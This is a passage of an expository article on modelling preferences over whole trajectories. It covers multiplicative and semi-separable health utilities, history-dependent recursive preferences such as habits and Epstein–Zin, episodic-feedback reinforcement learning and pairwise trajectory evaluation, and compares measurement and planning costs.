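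Suppose a good year is worth 1 and lowers the value of later years by 5%, while a bad year is worth 0.5 and lowers it by 20%. If later years are worth 8 before that reduction, turning this year from bad to good raises the total from 0.5 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.9 to 1 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.6. The total rises by 1.7, although the year itself improves by only 0.5. So the best treatment now can depend on how good later years will be, although the best treatment later doesn't depend on what happens now.

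Herrero (2001), in *Individual Evidence of Independence in Health Profiles Evaluation*, tested for this asymmetry using questionnaires for three age groups. On average, people's choices satisfied independence in both directions, as sums and products require. At the individual level, however, choices about the future were significantly more independent of the past than choices about the past were of the future, in every age group. This favors the semi-separable model over a product, but choices about the future may still often depend on the past.

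Bleichrodt and Filko did not test the semi-separable model, which Guerrero and Herrero developed further in *A semi-separable utility function for health profiles* (2005). They considered it hard to test because researchers would have to compare choices people make at different times.

Multipliers also make it harder to learn values from choices. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, with a plain sum, one can infer the value of every later stretch of a trajectory from choices between gambles over trajectories from one starting state. The value of a stretch is the value of the beginning and the stretch together, minus the value of the beginning. With multipliers, this difference is a multiplier times the value of the stretch, and it may not be possible to infer the two factors separately from the choices. This doesn't affect planning from that starting state, but it matters for comparing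 trajectories that start in different states. In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh left it to future work to develop efficient learning algorithms for such preferences and to find real situations where people have them.

### Recursive preferences with memory

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, combines memory with a more general way of joining the present to the future:

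value now = W(memory, what happens now, M(memory, possible values of the rest))

M turns the uncertain values of the future into one number, and W combines that number with the present reward. If M takes the average and W discounts it and adds the present reward, the result is the usual discounted sum.

The paper is about consumption, but its analysis also applies to other streams of payoffs. It derives the formula from six conditions and a technical assumption that every uncertain future is exactly as good as some certain one:

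1. The person can consistently rank all combinations of a past and a plan for the future.
2. Small changes never cause jumps in the ranking.
3. If one plan will be at least as good as another whatever happens next, it is at least as good now.
4. In the last period, the ranking follows a given value for each complete history.
5. More consumption now is better if the value of every possible future stays the same.
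6. The ranking of uncertain futures does not depend on current consumption.

The third condition excludes people whose weights start again from each new present.

To find out what the planner must remember, the paper groups histories much as Pitis suggests. Two histories in a group must also give every future plan the same value, not just the same rank, and must still belong together after any identical next step. The planner then needs to remember only which group its history is in, and no coarser grouping would be enough. It works backwards from the last period through all combinations of physical state and group, using M and W instead of averaging and adding. If the available choices depend only on these combinations, the resulting policy is as good as any that uses the full history.

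One example is a person who gets used to a standard of living. The memory is a single number, the habit level z, which summarizes all past consumption. The reward depends on how far current consumption c exceeds z. After each period, the habit becomes αz + (1 − α)c. If α is 0.5 and the habit is 2, consuming 4 exceeds the habit by 2. The habit then rises to 3, so consuming 4 again exceeds it by only 1.

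Epstein–Zin preferences, another example, separate caution about gambles from dislike of uneven consumption. A discounted sum uses the same curve for both, but here M has its own parameter. Setting that parameter to 0.5 makes a coin flip between future values of 0 and 20 worth (½ × √20)² = 5, which matches the cautious person, while W can still penalize unevenness very little.

Not every memory has a clear interpretation. In an example about anxiety, disasters raise a number that represents the person's estimated chance of another disaster and also directly lowers their well-being. Someone who becomes more careful after a disaster may expect another one or may dislike feeling anxious, and it may be impossible to tell which from their choices.

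The theorem guarantees the smallest possible memory, but in the worst case that memory must hold the full history. The paper shows how to plan for such preferences, but it does not fit any of its examples to people's choices, so it does not show how common these preferences are.

### Valuing whole trajectories

The most general approach makes no assumption about how periods combine. In health, this means asking people for the healthy-years equivalent of every possible sequence of health states. With 5 states and 10 periods, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences. At one minute each, the interviews would take about 81 years of full-time work.

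Researchers can value only the few profiles that matter, as in the diabetes study with four treatment sequences. This works if each treatment leads to a handful of typical profiles, but not if a planner can change the treatment in every period, because every profile that might result would then need a value.

Healthy-years equivalents (H) are also not utilities, since averaging them would ignore the cautious person's attitude to risk. To evaluate risky treatments, researchers would have to measure this person's utility curve for length of life and average √H instead of H.

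The number of values falls if a few features are enough to describe a trajectory. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, study agents that receive a single score from 0 to K − 1 at the end of each episode. The probability of score i is

e^(wᵢ · φ) / (sum over all scores j of e^(wⱼ · φ))

where φ lists the features of the trajectory and wᵢ holds the weights for score i. The agent tries to maximize its expected score.

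Elahi and colleagues tested this on an 8 × 8 grid, where the agent had 50 steps to collect three coins and reach a goal without ending up in a danger cell. Seven features described each trajectory: whether the agent had collected each coin, whether it finished at the goal or in the danger cell, and how far it finished from each of them. With four possible scores, there are only 28 weights to learn. They report that the agent learned an optimal policy in runs of 6,000 episodes, though more slowly when they made some of the scores random. A program generated all the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well people's scores would fit the formula.

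Elahi and colleagues also prove that the agent's total shortfall over N episodes grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many episodes would then halve the upper bound on the average shortfall per episode. However, the proof assumes that a matrix computed from the data is invertible. It never is, because adding the same numbers to the weights for every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing the weights for one score at zero should solve this.

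Planning is harder than with per-step rewards, because the best move can depend on which coins the agent already has. The practical version of the algorithm chooses moves based only on the current cell. Elahi and colleagues warn that policies with memory often become intractable when episodes are long. In this task, though, the agent would only need to track which of the three coins it has and how many steps are left. Tracking the coins turns 64 cells into at most 512 states, and the agent could receive the expected score as a reward on the last step. A score for a whole episode can therefore be written as a sum of per-step rewards over a small set of states if it depends on only a few facts about the past.

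Maximizing the expected score also treats the levels as evenly spaced, so a guaranteed 1 is as good as a coin flip between 0 and 2. If raters mean only that 2 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 0, the agent may take the wrong risks.

*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compares trajectories in pairs instead of scoring them. It concerns task success rather than human values, and its main principle is that making the same progress sooner is better. One of its measures counts how many levels of progress each agent reached first. Across several benchmarks, about 75% of comparisons based only on success or failure ended in a tie, versus roughly 35% for measures of this kind.

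Such a measure can rank finished runs, but it can't always serve as an agent's goal. Suppose three agents reach each third of a task after these numbers of steps:

| Agent | One third | Two thirds | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A beats B at two of the three levels, B beats C at two, and C beats A at two. No way of scoring individual trajectories can reproduce this cycle, so an agent has no score to maximize.

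### Measurement costs more than planning

The table compares the main options for 5 states, 10 periods and 2 treatments per period. A planning step is one combination of period, state, memory and treatment that the planner has to evaluate. The counts assume that any state can follow any other and leave out the discount factor.

| Form | Values to measure | Planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with one reward function | 5 | 100 |
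| Sum with a weight for each period | 14 | 100 |
| Sum with a reward function for each period | 50 | 100 |
| Power of the total, state values in steps of 0.25 | 6 | 1,900 |
| Peak-end rule, remembering the worst state | 6 | 280 |
| Reward depends on the previous state | 30 | 460 |
| Reward depends on time in the current state | 50 | 550 |
| Product with one k for all periods | 6 | 100 |
| Multiplier for each state | 10 | 100 |
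| Habit with 20 levels | 5, plus a curve and the habit's persistence | 2,000 |
| Whole profiles | 9,765,625 | 24,414,060 |

Measuring 50 values can be too much for an interview, even though a computer can manage 24 million planning steps. Suppose researchers can collect 500 answers, and each answer measures one value with the same random error. If there are 5 values, each gets 100 answers, but if there are 50, each gets only 10 and the typical error is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Replacing one reward function with ten then improves the estimates only if the differences between periods are large compared with this extra error. Estimating a single k takes far fewer answers, but it helps only if the person's interactions mostly go in one direction.
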